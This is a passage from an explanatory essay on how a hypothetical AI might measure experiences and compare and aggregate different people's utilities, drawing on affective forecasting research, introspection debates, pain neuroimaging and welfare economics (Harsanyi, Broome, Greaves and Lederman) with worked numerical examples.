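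Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background, and asked them about their mood many times over a week. The two groups' moods were about the same, although the healthy people had predicted that dialysis would make them much more miserable.

The gap is sometimes smaller. Yvette Peeters and Anne Stiggelbout (2010) combined many comparisons between patients and the public and found an average difference of a few hundredths of a point for the time trade-off and hardly any for the standard gamble. The direction of the error may also depend on the condition. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that people underestimate how bad chronic pain and mental illness are, because these are hard to imagine and to get used to.

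The patients may not always be right. They know what dialysis is like, but they may have forgotten what it was like to be healthy. Illness may also have changed what they care about, which is different from correcting a mistake. The mood ratings help because they don't require anyone to compare two lives, but they measure only mood. A patient could be cheerful all week and still be willing to give up several years of life to be able to travel.

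Another possible explanation is that the two groups use the scale differently. A patient who has spent months in hospital may rate an ordinary day an 8 because she compares it with worse days, while a healthy person might rate the same day a 5.

### When the same number means different things

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk found good evidence for this problem in research on taste. Some people, whom she calls supertasters, taste things unusually intensely. They have more of the small structures on the tongue that contain taste buds, and they find a chemical called PROP extremely bitter, while other people can hardly taste it.

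Suppose supertasters and other people rate sweetness on a scale that ends at "very strong". Each person takes this to mean "very strong for a taste", and can compare only with tastes they have experienced themselves. If a supertaster's strongest tastes are twice as intense as another person's, both can rate a cola 7 out of 10 even though the supertaster's experience is twice as strong.

Bartoshuk solved this by asking people to compare tastes with a sensation from another sense, such as the loudness of a sound. A sound seems roughly twice as loud when it goes up by 10 decibels. So if one person matches the cola to a sound of 80 decibels and another matches it to 90, the second finds it about twice as sweet, assuming they both hear loudness the same way. She used this method, and a related scale that runs up to the strongest sensation of any kind, to show differences between groups that hadn't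 appeared on ordinary scales.

The condition about hearing matters because the method needs a sense that is unrelated to taste. Nobody thinks that supertasters hear sounds as unusually loud, so differences in hearing should average out over large groups. It is harder to see what could serve as the standard of comparison for pleasure and suffering in general. If some people feel everything more intensely, that difference will affect both sides of every comparison they make and cancel out.

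A rating scale also works poorly for the most intense experiences. A person who has rated her worst headache a 10 has no higher number left for the worse pain of kidney stones. She can rate the kidney stones a 10 as well or lower her rating of the headache, but either way the same numbers now cover a much larger range of pain.

Qualia Computing's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* argues that the most intense experiences are many times more intense than their ratings suggest. One of its examples is the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insects sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. A honeybee was a 2 and a harvester ant was a 3. Schmidt said that each step was worth about ten of the step below, so a 4, two steps above a honeybee, would be equivalent to about 100 honeybee stings. Taken at face value, the ratings would make a 4 only twice as bad as a 2.

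The article connects this with Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference people can notice grows with the size of what they are comparing. If you can't tell 100 grams from 105, you can't tell 200 from 210 either. One explanation is that the senses compress strong signals before we experience them. The other is that the experience is as large as the signal, but we are bad at noticing differences between large experiences. The article favours the second explanation for pleasure and pain. Both explanations fit the same ratings, so asking people for more ratings of the same kind won't show which is right.

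The Qualia Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which people named their three best and three worst experiences and said how many times better or worse one was than another. Some people gave very large multiples. The best experiences often included falling in love and the birth of a child, and the worst often included kidney stones, childbirth and the death of a parent.

This was a small exploratory study, and its participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. They were not a random sample of any population, and the researchers had to filter out bots. The participants also relied on memory, which has the problems described above. Someone who says that one pain was "a hundred times worse" than another may have made an estimate, or may mean that it was a lot worse. The survey is a reason to take the idea seriously, but we can't use it to determine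 how large the differences are.

It is similarly hard to describe an experience to people who haven't had it. Most of us can talk about toothache because we remember having one. People who meditate for long periods describe states of absorption called *jhanas*, in which bliss can become strong enough to displace physical pain. Some people with epilepsy have seizures that begin with a few seconds of extraordinary joy, which one patient compared to velvet. A character in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* says that healthy people can't imagine this joy, and Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, was probably describing his own seizures.

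We can learn from these descriptions that the experience was very good and unlike ordinary pleasures, but not much about what it was like. They aren't enough to determine whether the meditator's bliss and the patient's joy are the same kind of state. In the running case, "ecstasy" could mean either, or something no human has had. If nobody has been in the state the AI intends to produce, the utilities in the first column of the table are based on guesses.

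### Whether people know how they feel right now

So far, momentary ratings have served as the check on memories and forecasts. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people are often wrong about their current experience too, even when paying attention.

He gives the example of his wife telling him, from the look on his face, that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He thinks about it, sincerely decides that he isn't angry, and is wrong. He also points out that most people believe they see a wide area clearly, until they hold a playing card off to one side and find how little they can make out away from the centre of their vision.

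Schwitzgebel also draws on reports of dreams. In a 1942 survey, about seven in ten American students said they rarely or never dreamed in colour. When he repeated the survey about sixty years later, fewer than one in five said so. He thinks black-and-white films more likely influenced what people said about their dreams than the dreams themselves. The students were reporting from memory, but the case shows how a whole population can be wrong in the same direction without anyone noticing.

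The main reply is that these are hard cases. Tim Bayne and Maja Spener, in *Introspective Humility* (2010), accept that we are unreliable about some features of experience but don't think this should make us doubt all of them. You can know that you have a headache even if you don't know how sharp the edges of your visual field are. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who debated Schwitzgebel in a 2007 book, adds that people become more reliable with the right method. He gives them a beeper that goes off at random, asks them to note what was in their experience just before each beep, and interviews them in detail soon afterwards.

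This reply seems right for ranking experiences that differ greatly. Only an extraordinary argument could show that someone screaming with a kidney stone is enjoying himself. Schwitzgebel makes no such claim, though he notes that even pain has unclear cases, such as a sensation that might be a mild pain or an itch.

This reply helps less with comparing absorption in work and quiet contentment, because both are more like doing the dishes than having a kidney stone. A person absorbed in work isn't paying attention to how she feels, and if she stops to check, she is no longer absorbed. Quiet contentment is so mild that people might confuse it with not feeling much at all.

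### Reading brains instead

Because people make so many mistakes in reporting their experiences, an AI might prefer to measure experiences directly in the brain. Researchers have made some progress in measuring pain this way. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, to identify a pattern of activity associated with pain. They tested it in four studies with 114 people. In a new group, the pattern correctly identified 93% of the cases of painful heat and 93% of the cases of harmless warmth. An opioid painkiller weakened the response, as expected if the pattern tracks pain.

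Luke Chang and colleagues (2015) did the same for the unpleasant feelings people get from disturbing photographs. Their pattern distinguished strong reactions from weak ones with 93.5% accuracy. Physical pain had little effect on it, so it was not simply responding to anything unpleasant.

More recent work has tried to predict how much pain a person will feel. Nahian Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) injected 150 healthy volunteers with a substance that makes the jaw ache for several weeks. They measured the speed of a common brain rhythm and how easily magnetic pulses could activate the motor cortex. They used data from 100 of the volunteers to build a model that predicts who will be highly sensitive to the pain, then tested it on the other 50. Given one person from the high-sensitivity group and one from the low, the model would correctly identify the more sensitive person about 88% of the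 time.

These figures come from fairly easy tests. Telling painful heat from warmth is much easier than telling a pain of 6 from a pain of 7, and no one has a comparable measure for telling ecstasy from contentment. Results for differences between people are mixed. Marie-Eve Hoeppli and colleagues (2022) scanned 101 people during painful heat. A person's brain activity went up when they received more heat and reported more pain, but it did not show which people reported more pain than others.

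A superintelligence could presumably build far better instruments, but it would still face a more basic difficulty because all of these measures depend on reports. Researchers develop a measure by scanning people while they rate their pain and looking for a pattern of activity that predicts the ratings. They then test whether the pattern predicts other people's ratings. In the jaw study, the volunteers' own pain diaries determined who counted as highly sensitive. A perfect score on such a test would mean that the instrument always predicts what people say.

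The instrument can still be more accurate than the individual reports it learned from, because averaging reports reduces their random errors. Suppose that people's ratings are typically off by 2 points in a random direction. If we average 100 independent ratings of the same state, the typical error shrinks to 2 / √100 = 0.2 points. But if everyone also rates the state 1 point too low, the average will still be 1 point too low however many ratings we collect, and so will the instrument's prediction.

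A defender of brain reading could point to the history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Later they trusted thermometers over their own sense of touch. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and hot to a hand that has just been in cold water, and we say that the sense of touch is wrong.

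Something similar could happen with pain. If an AI found one brain process that explained people's ratings, their facial expressions, their efforts to escape and the effects of painkillers, it would have reason to trust its measurements of that process over a single rating that conflicted with them. It might even find where the pain signal gets lost on its way to speech, as the signal for anger presumably did when Schwitzgebel denied being angry.

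The comparison is imperfect because scientists could study temperature without relying on feelings. Heat expands mercury and melts ice whether or not anyone feels it. With pain, the feeling is what we are trying to measure. Facial expressions and efforts to escape are only its effects, and the experiments on wanting and liking showed that one of those effects can be very misleading. Sevilla proposes that the same type of brain state always goes with the same type of attitude to one's life, which would let us compare people by comparing their brains. This is plausible if two brains are very similar. If they differ, we need to know which differences affect how the person feels, and to find that out we again have to ask people.

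### Which mistakes an AI could correct

An AI that could predict what anyone would report in any state could correct many errors. It could compare people's memories with what they said at the time, and tell the student in the cold-water experiment that he had rated the longer trial as painful throughout. It could tell the healthy person how she would rate her mood after a year on dialysis. It could average out random errors. It could also detect when two people use the same word for different states, or different words for the same state, and for many pairs of people it could find a common reference point, as Bartoshuk did with sounds.

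Most of these corrections check one kind of report against another and assume that reports made in the moment are the better guide to how an experience felt. That is reasonable, because people reporting in the moment don't have to remember or imagine anything. Memories still matter, though. Someone who knows that the longer trial contains more pain, and still wants it because she will remember it more fondly, is not mistaken about how it feels.

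If an error affects everyone's in-the-moment reports in the same way, there is no independent check on it. If all people mistook mild boredom for contentment, their momentary ratings would agree, and so would any instrument trained on those ratings. There is also no independent check on whether someone feels everything more or less intensely than other people do, because comparing that person's own experiences won't reveal it. An AI could look for both problems by developing a theory of how brains produce feelings, but the evidence for that theory would also consist largely of reports.

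How serious this is depends on what makes an experience good. If goodness is a felt quality, as Hewitt thinks, there is a fact about how much of it ecstasy contains, and all our reports could be wrong about that fact. If the better experience is the one people prefer once they are well informed, there is less for them to be wrong about. The AI could correct their beliefs about the three states and ask them again which gambles they would take.

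Suppose the superintelligence did all of this, and everyone who tried the two states rated ecstasy at 10 and contentment at 7, with 0 for feeling nothing either way. It would have good evidence that ecstasy feels better. If the points are evenly spaced, ecstasy is about 1.4 times as pleasant as contentment. If each point is a tenfold increase, as Schmidt said of his sting ratings, ecstasy is 1,000 times as pleasant, but the ratings would be the same in both cases.

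## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

Suppose the AI has corrected every mistake it can, and the nine people in the running example still give the same numbers. The obvious next step is to add up each column. Ecstasy gets 4.0, absorbed work gets 3 + 2 × 0.45 = 3.9, and contentment gets 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 = 3.0, so ecstasy narrowly comes first.

But we could just as well multiply the last two people's numbers by ten, which leaves their preferences unchanged. The totals are then 4 for ecstasy, 12 for absorbed work and 21 for contentment, so contentment ranks first by a wide margin.

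The choice of zero point on each person's scale doesn't affect a ranking by total utility. If we add 100 to every number in one person's row, all three totals go up by 100 and the ranking stays the same. Adding utilities therefore requires only unit comparisons, which are claims about whose gain is larger. A planner who wanted to help the worst off first would also need level comparisons, to find out who they are.

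### Whether anyone can compare two people's gains

The best-known sceptic about such comparisons is the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in the 1930s. As Sevilla presents the problem, I can feel only my own pleasure. I can watch what other people do, but two people can behave in the same way and feel differently, so their behaviour won't show whose pleasure is greater. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) describes a broad consensus among economists, stemming partly from Robbins, that comparing people's gains systematically requires a value judgement from outside.

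Many economists responded by studying choices, which anyone can observe. Sevilla doubts that this avoids the problem, because to count something as a choice rather than a reflex or sleepwalking, we already have to assume something about what went on in the person's mind.

One reply to Robbins is that his argument would rule out too much of what we know. We can't feel a stranger's kidney stone, but we are sure that it hurts more than our own mild itch. If the privacy of feelings ruled out that comparison, it would presumably also rule out knowing that strangers feel anything at all. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some comparisons between people are true, and would reject a theory of well-being that denied all of them.

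Greaves and Lederman also point out that it is hard to avoid comparisons between people. Some economists tried to avoid them by approving any policy whose winners could compensate its losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually paid. By this test, a policy that brings a billionaire $1,000 and costs a poor family $900 is an improvement. Greaves and Lederman object that the test implicitly relies on a very implausible comparison, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, however rich they are.

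A superintelligence can also address Robbins's problem by studying people's brains as well as their behaviour. The problem is about what we can know, so better instruments should make it less serious.

I think these replies refute the claim that all comparisons are meaningless, but they don't show that comparisons can be precise. Kidney stones and itches are easy to compare because the difference is huge, but ecstasy beat absorbed work by only 4.0 to 3.9. If the four people who love ecstasy felt everything 3% less strongly than the others, ecstasy's total would be 4 × 0.97 = 3.88 and absorbed work would win.

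### Equal range and equal variance

The simplest way to fix a scale ignores feelings and applies the same formula to everyone's utilities. *Equal range* puts each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1:

new utility = (u − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The numbers in the running case already have this form, so with everyone weighted equally, the equal-range totals are 4.0, 3.9 and 3.0.

*Equal variance* takes account of the options in between as well. It measures each utility from that person's average, m, and divides by the standard deviation, s, which is a measure of how spread out the person's utilities are:

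new utility = (u − m) / s, where s = √(average of (u − m)²)

Take one of the four people in the first row, whose utilities are 1, 0 and 0.1. The average is 0.367. The squared distances from it are 0.401, 0.134 and 0.071, which average 0.202, so s is √0.202 = 0.450. Ecstasy becomes (1 − 0.367) / 0.450 = 1.41. Doing the same for everybody gives the following numbers. (The totals use unrounded figures.)

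| Group | Ecstasy (E) | Absorbed work (A) | Quiet contentment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 1.41 | −0.82 | −0.59 |
| Each of the three | −0.93 | 1.39 | −0.46 |
| Each of the two | −1.18 | −0.08 | 1.26 |
| Total for all nine | 0.49 | 0.74 | −1.23 |

Absorbed work now wins, with the same nine people and the same preferences.

The winner changes because people rate their middle options differently. The four put contentment at 0.1, close to their worst state, so their standard deviation is large, with two utilities near the bottom and one at the top. The last two people put absorbed work near the middle of their scale, so their standard deviation is smaller (0.409). Dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the four people's utilities more. On the new scale, the distance from worst to best is 2.22 for each of the four, 2.31 for each of the three and 2.45 for each of the two.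 Choosing absorbed work over ecstasy lowers the four people's total utility by about 8.9 and raises the other five people's total by about 9.1.

It is hard to say which formula is better. With equal range, a person's influence doesn't depend on where the middle options fall. With equal variance it does, so listing two almost identical kinds of contentment as separate options could change how much influence each person has. (Greaves and Lederman mention a cruder method that only counts how many places apart two options are in someone's ordering, which is close to a voting rule.)

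Both formulas also let an option that nobody chooses affect the result. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two people and three options, where lower costs are better. Option x has a cost of 2 for the first person and 4 for the second, y has costs of 4 and 2, and z has a cost of 3 for each. Each person's costs have a range of 2, so x and y tie at 2/2 + 4/2 = 3. If z's costs change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, so x scores 2/3 + 4/6 = 1.33 and y scores 4/3 + 2/6 = 1.67. Option x now wins, although neither person's costs for x or y have changed.

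Sevilla objects to equal range on the more basic ground that some people may feel more than others. He imagines two people, Mack and Jenny, who would make the same choice between any two options. Mack's happiness might still depend far more than Jenny's on getting what he wants. Or one person might be depressed even with his favourite option while another is happy with hers. Equal range treats them all as equally well off at their best, and equal variance doesn't account for these differences either.

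In the running case, if the two people who prefer contentment feel everything twice as strongly as the other seven, we should double their equal-range utilities. The totals are then 4.0 for ecstasy, 4.8 for absorbed work and 5.0 for contentment. So any of the three states can rank first, depending on how we set the units.

A defender of equal range could reply that it is meant to give everyone an equal say, as a vote does, not to measure feelings. We don't give extra votes to people who care more. I find this fairly convincing here because the nine people are deciding what other minds will experience, so their own happiness is not the main thing at stake. But then the total shows which state is a fair compromise between the nine, not which state does the most good.

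### Preferences about being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi hoped to derive comparisons between people from preferences themselves. Greaves and Lederman explain the idea with two people in a restaurant, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena can also have preferences about being Laurence. She might rather be herself, with her own tastes, eating meat than be Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. This is an *extended preference*, a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person, with that person's tastes, in another situation.

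Extended preferences, combined with gambles, would give us a common unit. Suppose a woman assigns 1 to being one of the four ecstasy lovers in ecstasy, and 0 to being one of them in absorbed work. She would be indifferent between being a contentment lover in contentment and a gamble with an 80% chance of the first life and a 20% chance of the second. For being a contentment lover in ecstasy, the chance of the first life would only have to be 30%. On her scale, contentment lovers gain 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 from getting contentment instead of ecstasy, half of what ecstasy lovers gain from getting ecstasy instead of absorbed work. The AI should then halve the two contentment lovers' utilities.

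Greaves and Lederman argue that these preferences make sense even though Makena can't possibly be Laurence. They use a case from the philosopher John Perry, who is in a supermarket and notices that somebody is spilling sugar. He straightens the sack in his own cart only when he realises that *he* is the one making the mess. If he had forgotten his name, believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have been enough to make him straighten it. Some beliefs are about who one is, so some preferences can be too. Makena can have such a preference without forgetting who she is, because people can prefer things that they know aren't true.

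A more serious problem is that people's extended preferences might differ. Someone else might judge that contentment lovers gain twice as much as ecstasy lovers, and so want the AI to double the last two people's utilities instead of halving them.

Harsanyi thought that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. If one person would rather live an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another would rather live a quiet life with a taste for quiet, something in their genes or upbringing must have caused the difference. He proposed adding those causes to the description of each life. He thought people would agree once they compared lives described this fully.

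Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake. He would rather be an academic with an academic's character than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. His own history caused him to value knowledge. He can add both people's histories to the descriptions, but he will still judge the descriptions by the values his own history gave him.

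Broome also shows where the mathematics goes wrong. Suppose that your preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on your age, t, in this way:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and natural logarithms, U rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 4.01 at age 80. It is tempting to conclude that you are better off at 80, or would prefer to be 80. But if we divide the formula by t/100, we get another one that represents exactly the same preferences at every age:

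V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

V falls from 18.85 at age 20 to 5.02 at age 80. Both formulas correctly rank combinations of comfort and excitement for a person of a given age, but neither contains information about which age is better. Harsanyi's argument relies on a similar formula, with a person's whole history in place of age. The formula is the same for everybody, but it gives a separate ranking of lives for each history and doesn't combine these rankings into one.

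Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If I had all of Laurence's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left. That life would therefore be exactly as good for me as it is for Laurence, and the same goes for anyone else who imagines being him. So if people prefer what is better for them, they should all rank the lives the same way.

Broome accepts everything except the last step. My preference can't be what makes Laurence's life better than Makena's. At most, if I am rational and well informed, it might match an independent fact about whose life is better. But he doubts that there is such a fact for every pair of lives, because people can reasonably give different weights to knowledge and luxury. He suspects that those who disagree with him assume that only one thing, such as happiness, makes a life good.

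If he is right, giving everyone full information would not be enough to make them agree. But there is a common ranking if Hewitt is right that goodness is a single felt quality. The AI would then do better to look for that quality than to ask people whom they would rather be.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, substantially revises Harsanyi's proposal but still has a spectator rank the possible lives of different people. According to Greaves and Lederman, when Adler's spectator compares two people's lives, she is judging that one of them is better off. They object that this judgement is a belief and not a preference, so it can't help anyone who thinks that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. Being well off doesn't consist in other people thinking that you are. People who hold other theories of well-being can still use Adler's approach, provided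 they have some reason to trust the spectator.

Greaves and Lederman's main objection applies even if people have genuine extended preferences. In their example, Olga values scholarship and Neil values money. Suppose that Neil would be the more talented researcher and Olga the more talented banker, but Olga still wants to do research and Neil still wants to work in a bank. Everyone, whatever their tastes, would rather be the more talented of two researchers or of two bankers.

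If well-being consists in satisfying preferences, we should respect what Olga and Neil want for their own lives. It also seems right to accept any comparison that everyone agrees on. But then we get the following results.

1. Olga is better off as a researcher than as a banker, because she prefers it.
2. Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone would rather be her.
3. Neil is better off as a banker than as a researcher, because he prefers it.
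4. Neil as a researcher is better off than Olga as a researcher, because everyone would rather be him.

These comparisons form a circle, so they can't be a ranking. Olga and Neil are each consistent, since Olga ranks both research careers above both banking careers and Neil does the reverse.

Greaves and Lederman see three possible solutions and think all of them are bad. One is to overrule Olga's or Neil's preference about their own life, but we would then be abandoning the theory that extended preferences were supposed to rescue.

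Alternatively, we could say that rational, informed people never prefer the worse of two lives. Olga would then have to accept that banking is better for Neil. But if two such people still disagreed about whose life was better, neither life could be better. In a whole country, someone will disagree about almost every pair of lives. If even one rational, informed person thought education was bad for people, we couldn't say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical life without education.

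The remaining option is to say that rational, informed people prefer one life to another exactly when it is better. They would all agree, but only because the account is circular. A life would be better because rational people prefer it, and people would count as rational because they prefer better lives. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and defining rational people as those who believe true mathematics.

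I think these objections rule out getting all comparisons from extended preferences alone. They leave open a simpler possibility that Greaves and Lederman raise at the end of their paper. Perhaps some people want things more strongly than others, as when one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If so, the difference should presumably show up in their brains.

### Matching brain states

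Sevilla thinks comparisons should be about *evaluative attitudes*, meaning feelings such as satisfaction, sadness or boredom about one's life. He proposes that each type of attitude goes with a type of brain state, and that any difference in how strong an attitude feels goes with some physical difference in the brain. In principle, an AI could therefore find out which of two people feels an attitude more strongly.

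To put different people's preferences on one scale, the AI would have to identify the brain state that goes with each attitude and find the physical quantity that tracks its strength. As an example, Sevilla cites a report of a slow brain wave that lasts longer the more pain a person feels. The AI would also need to know that the quantity relates to strength in the same way in different brains. If Ben's waves last twice as long as Ana's, the AI can conclude that he is in more pain only if duration relates to pain in the same way for both.

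One solution, a method of Broome's that Sevilla describes, is to look for cases where two people's lives match. If two lives are the same in every respect that affects how good they are, they must be equally good. Two such matches, together with each person's preferences between gambles, are enough to fix a common scale.

Suppose Ana is one of the four who love ecstasy and Ben is one of the two who love contentment. The AI extends their scales to cover other experiences and finds that they are in the same state, in every way that matters, when Ana is at 0.2 on her scale and Ben is at 0.5 on his. They match again when she is at 0.6 and he is at 0.7. A difference of 0.4 on Ana's scale is therefore as large as a difference of 0.2 on Ben's, so Ben's unit is twice as large as Ana's. If the other contentment lover is like Ben and everyone else is like Ana, the AI should double the two contentment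 lovers' utilities. Contentment then wins with 5.0, against 4.8 for absorbed work and 4.0 for ecstasy.

A third match would test the method. When Ana is at 0.4, Ben should be at 0.6. If he is at 0.65, at least one of them is probably not choosing gambles in proportion to how good the outcomes are for them, perhaps because they dislike risk.

Sevilla's version of the method rules out the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a being with a brain exactly like yours but no feelings. Few people will object to this assumption. No two people have identical brains, so the AI must also know which differences to ignore. This is a bigger problem, because it requires a theory of well-being as well as a theory of the brain. For instance, the AI must not mistake wanting something strongly for enjoying it strongly.

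Sevilla also admits that perhaps no single attitude sums up how well off someone is. Some psychologists measure pleasant emotions and satisfaction with life, while others measure things such as autonomy, purpose and personal growth. If Ana is more satisfied and Ben has more purpose, even perfect measurements of both would not show who is better off.

Sevilla accepts that the same feeling might go with a quite different physical state in other species or forms of life. A scale that works for people might therefore be useless for a new artificial mind with no human-like brain states to match. The AI would also be measuring how strongly the nine people feel about the decision, which is different from how good each state would be for the minds that end up in it.

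### A unit that everyone shares

Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit without measuring feelings. They start with a group of people for whom one more dollar always adds the same amount to a person's utility, whatever else that person has. We can then measure everyone's gains in dollars.

They generalise this to anything we can "add" to a situation in the way we add dollars. Adding two units and then three must be the same as adding five. People's utilities share such a unit if, for every person and every situation x,

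u(x plus t units) = u(x) + t

Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner who accepts four conditions must rank options by adding up these utilities. The conditions are that the planner uses only comparisons of gains and losses, treats everyone alike, prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and ranks any two options by looking only at people's utilities for those two. Economists had already proved similar results by assuming that the utilities were comparable, but Caradonna and Raines say what would make them comparable.

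There is also a proven test for whether a given set of utilities shares a unit. Apart from a technical condition, the test is that in every situation, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. (Mathematically, no weighted sum of the gradients of people's utilities is zero when the weights add up to 1, even if some weights are negative.) So the utilities can't share a unit if there is a situation where no small change would raise everyone's utility.

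This is why the running case fails. If we take one person from each row, multiply the second person's utilities by 0.654 and the third person's by 0.769, and add the three rows, the total is 1 each for ecstasy, absorbed work and contentment. The total is also 1 for any gamble among these experiences, so a change that helps one of these people has to hurt another.

We can get around this by adding a fourth state, agony, that everyone hates. Suppose each person thinks agony is as far below their worst original state as that state is below their best, which puts agony at −1 in every row. Everyone would like to move some probability from agony to contentment, so we could use that move as the unit. We would then divide each person's utilities by what they gain from having contentment instead of agony, which is 1.1 for each of the four, 1.2 for each of the three and 2 for each of the two. But we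 could equally well use the move from agony to ecstasy, for which the gains are 2, 1 and 1.

A third kind of unit is an increase in the chance of escaping agony by a fixed factor. If we set the utility of agony to zero, doubling that chance doubles everyone's expected utility, so the logarithm of everyone's expected utility rises by the same amount. Adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities themselves, a rule economists call the *Nash product*. In the results below, only numbers in the same row are comparable.

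| Unit | Ecstasy (E) | Absorbed work (A) | Quiet contentment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agony to contentment | 3.64 | 2.95 | 1.86 |
| Agony to ecstasy | 2.00 | 3.90 | 2.80 |
| Chance of escaping agony (product) | 16.0 | 16.8 | 10.1 |

Ecstasy wins with the first unit, and absorbed work wins with the other two. A unit has to count the same for everyone, so using ecstasy as the unit shrinks the utilities of the people who love ecstasy most, and ecstasy loses.

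Caradonna and Raines show that if people's preferences over gambles are varied enough, every common unit either moves probability between outcomes, as in the first two rows, or multiplies the chance of avoiding the worst outcome, as in the third, or combines the two. The first kind leads to a weighted sum of utilities, which Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also supports. Equal range is a special case of the first kind when everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes.

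This rules out many ways of adding utilities, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining units to use. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between them requires further economic or moral considerations. They also don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel. If the two contentment lovers feel everything twice as strongly as the others, none of these units would reflect it.

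## Choosing weights and a rule for combining

Even when everyone's utilities are on a common scale, the AI needs a reason to add them. It could multiply them instead, or consider only the person who does worst. The best-known argument for adding is in Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about a fixed group of people and gambles over a fixed list of outcomes. Greaves sets out three assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

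1. The ranking of gambles by how good they are for a given person satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory, so that person has utilities.
2. The overall ranking of gambles satisfies the same conditions.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. (Economists call this the *Pareto condition*.)

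Harsanyi himself wrote about what people prefer, not what is good for them, which suits the nine people in the running case. From these assumptions he proved that the overall ranking must go by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

overall value = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where every weight a is positive

Other formulas can lead an AI to choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose outcome X gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, outcome Y gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and outcome Z gives them 0.4 each. Both would prefer a coin flip between X and Y, worth 0.5 to each of them, to Z. An AI that valued each outcome by multiplying the two utilities would value X and Y at 0 and Z at 0.16, so it would choose Z. An AI that added the utilities would value X and Y at 1 and Z at 0.8, so it would choose the coin flip over Z.

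Someone who cares about equality might side with the first AI, because the coin flip always leaves one person with nothing. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. The second assumption has critics too. It implies that if X and Y are equally good overall, flipping a coin is exactly as good as giving Ana what she wants, but many people think the coin flip is fairer.

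Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object that people should have final say over their tastes but not over matters of fact, so no one should have to follow a unanimous preference based on false beliefs. This is less of a problem for an AI that has already corrected people's factual mistakes. The Pareto condition also doesn't have to hold exactly, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of it still leave a rule close to a weighted sum.

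The bigger limitation is that the theorem allows any weights above zero. The unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary, so a weight means nothing until we fix the scale it applies to. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about equal weights, which the theorem can't guarantee unless the scale of each person's utilities already has a meaning.

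In the running case, the theorem doesn't rule out any ranking. Any change that helps some of the nine people hurts others, so the Pareto condition never applies, and suitable weights can put the three states in any order. For instance, if the three people who prefer absorbed work each have a weight of 1.1 and everyone else has a weight of 1, absorbed work beats ecstasy by 4.2 to 4.0.

### Whether the sum measures anything that matters

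Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Even if Harsanyi has shown that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of utilities, those utilities come from choices between gambles, and his theorem doesn't show that they measure how well off people are. For this reason, Weymark (2012) puts "weighted utilitarian" in quotation marks in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

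The objection makes a large difference in the running case. Suppose all nine people like taking risks, and the utilities in the table are the squares of how much each state is really worth to them. For the four who love ecstasy, contentment is worth √0.1 = 0.32, not 0.1. For the three who love absorbed work, it is worth √0.2 = 0.45, and for the last two, absorbed work is worth √0.45 = 0.67. The totals become 4.0 for ecstasy, 4.3 for absorbed work and 4.6 for contentment, which moves contentment from last to first even though everyone would still take the same gambles.

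Greaves replies that there may have been no further fact for Harsanyi to get wrong. She imagines someone helping to move cubic packages into a storeroom who asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length. If it means twice the volume, the doorway only has to be about 1.26 times as wide. The way we ordinarily talk about size settles which cube is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means.

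She tentatively concludes that "well-being" was also imprecise before the 1940s. Utilitarians could say which life was better for someone, but "how much better" had no precise meaning until Harsanyi gave it one. Physicists did something similar with "mass" after learning from the theory of relativity that the word had covered two different quantities.

There have been other attempts to resolve the dispute. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen ignored, though he doesn't accept their defence of Harsanyi. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares utilities from gambles with Franz Alt's older measure, which depends on which of two improvements is larger. It proves that the two measures coincide if Harsanyi's theorem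 and a similar theorem about Alt's measure both hold. This result seems to support Harsanyi, but the paper points out that it also gives anyone who thinks the two measures ought to differ a reason to reject one of his axioms.

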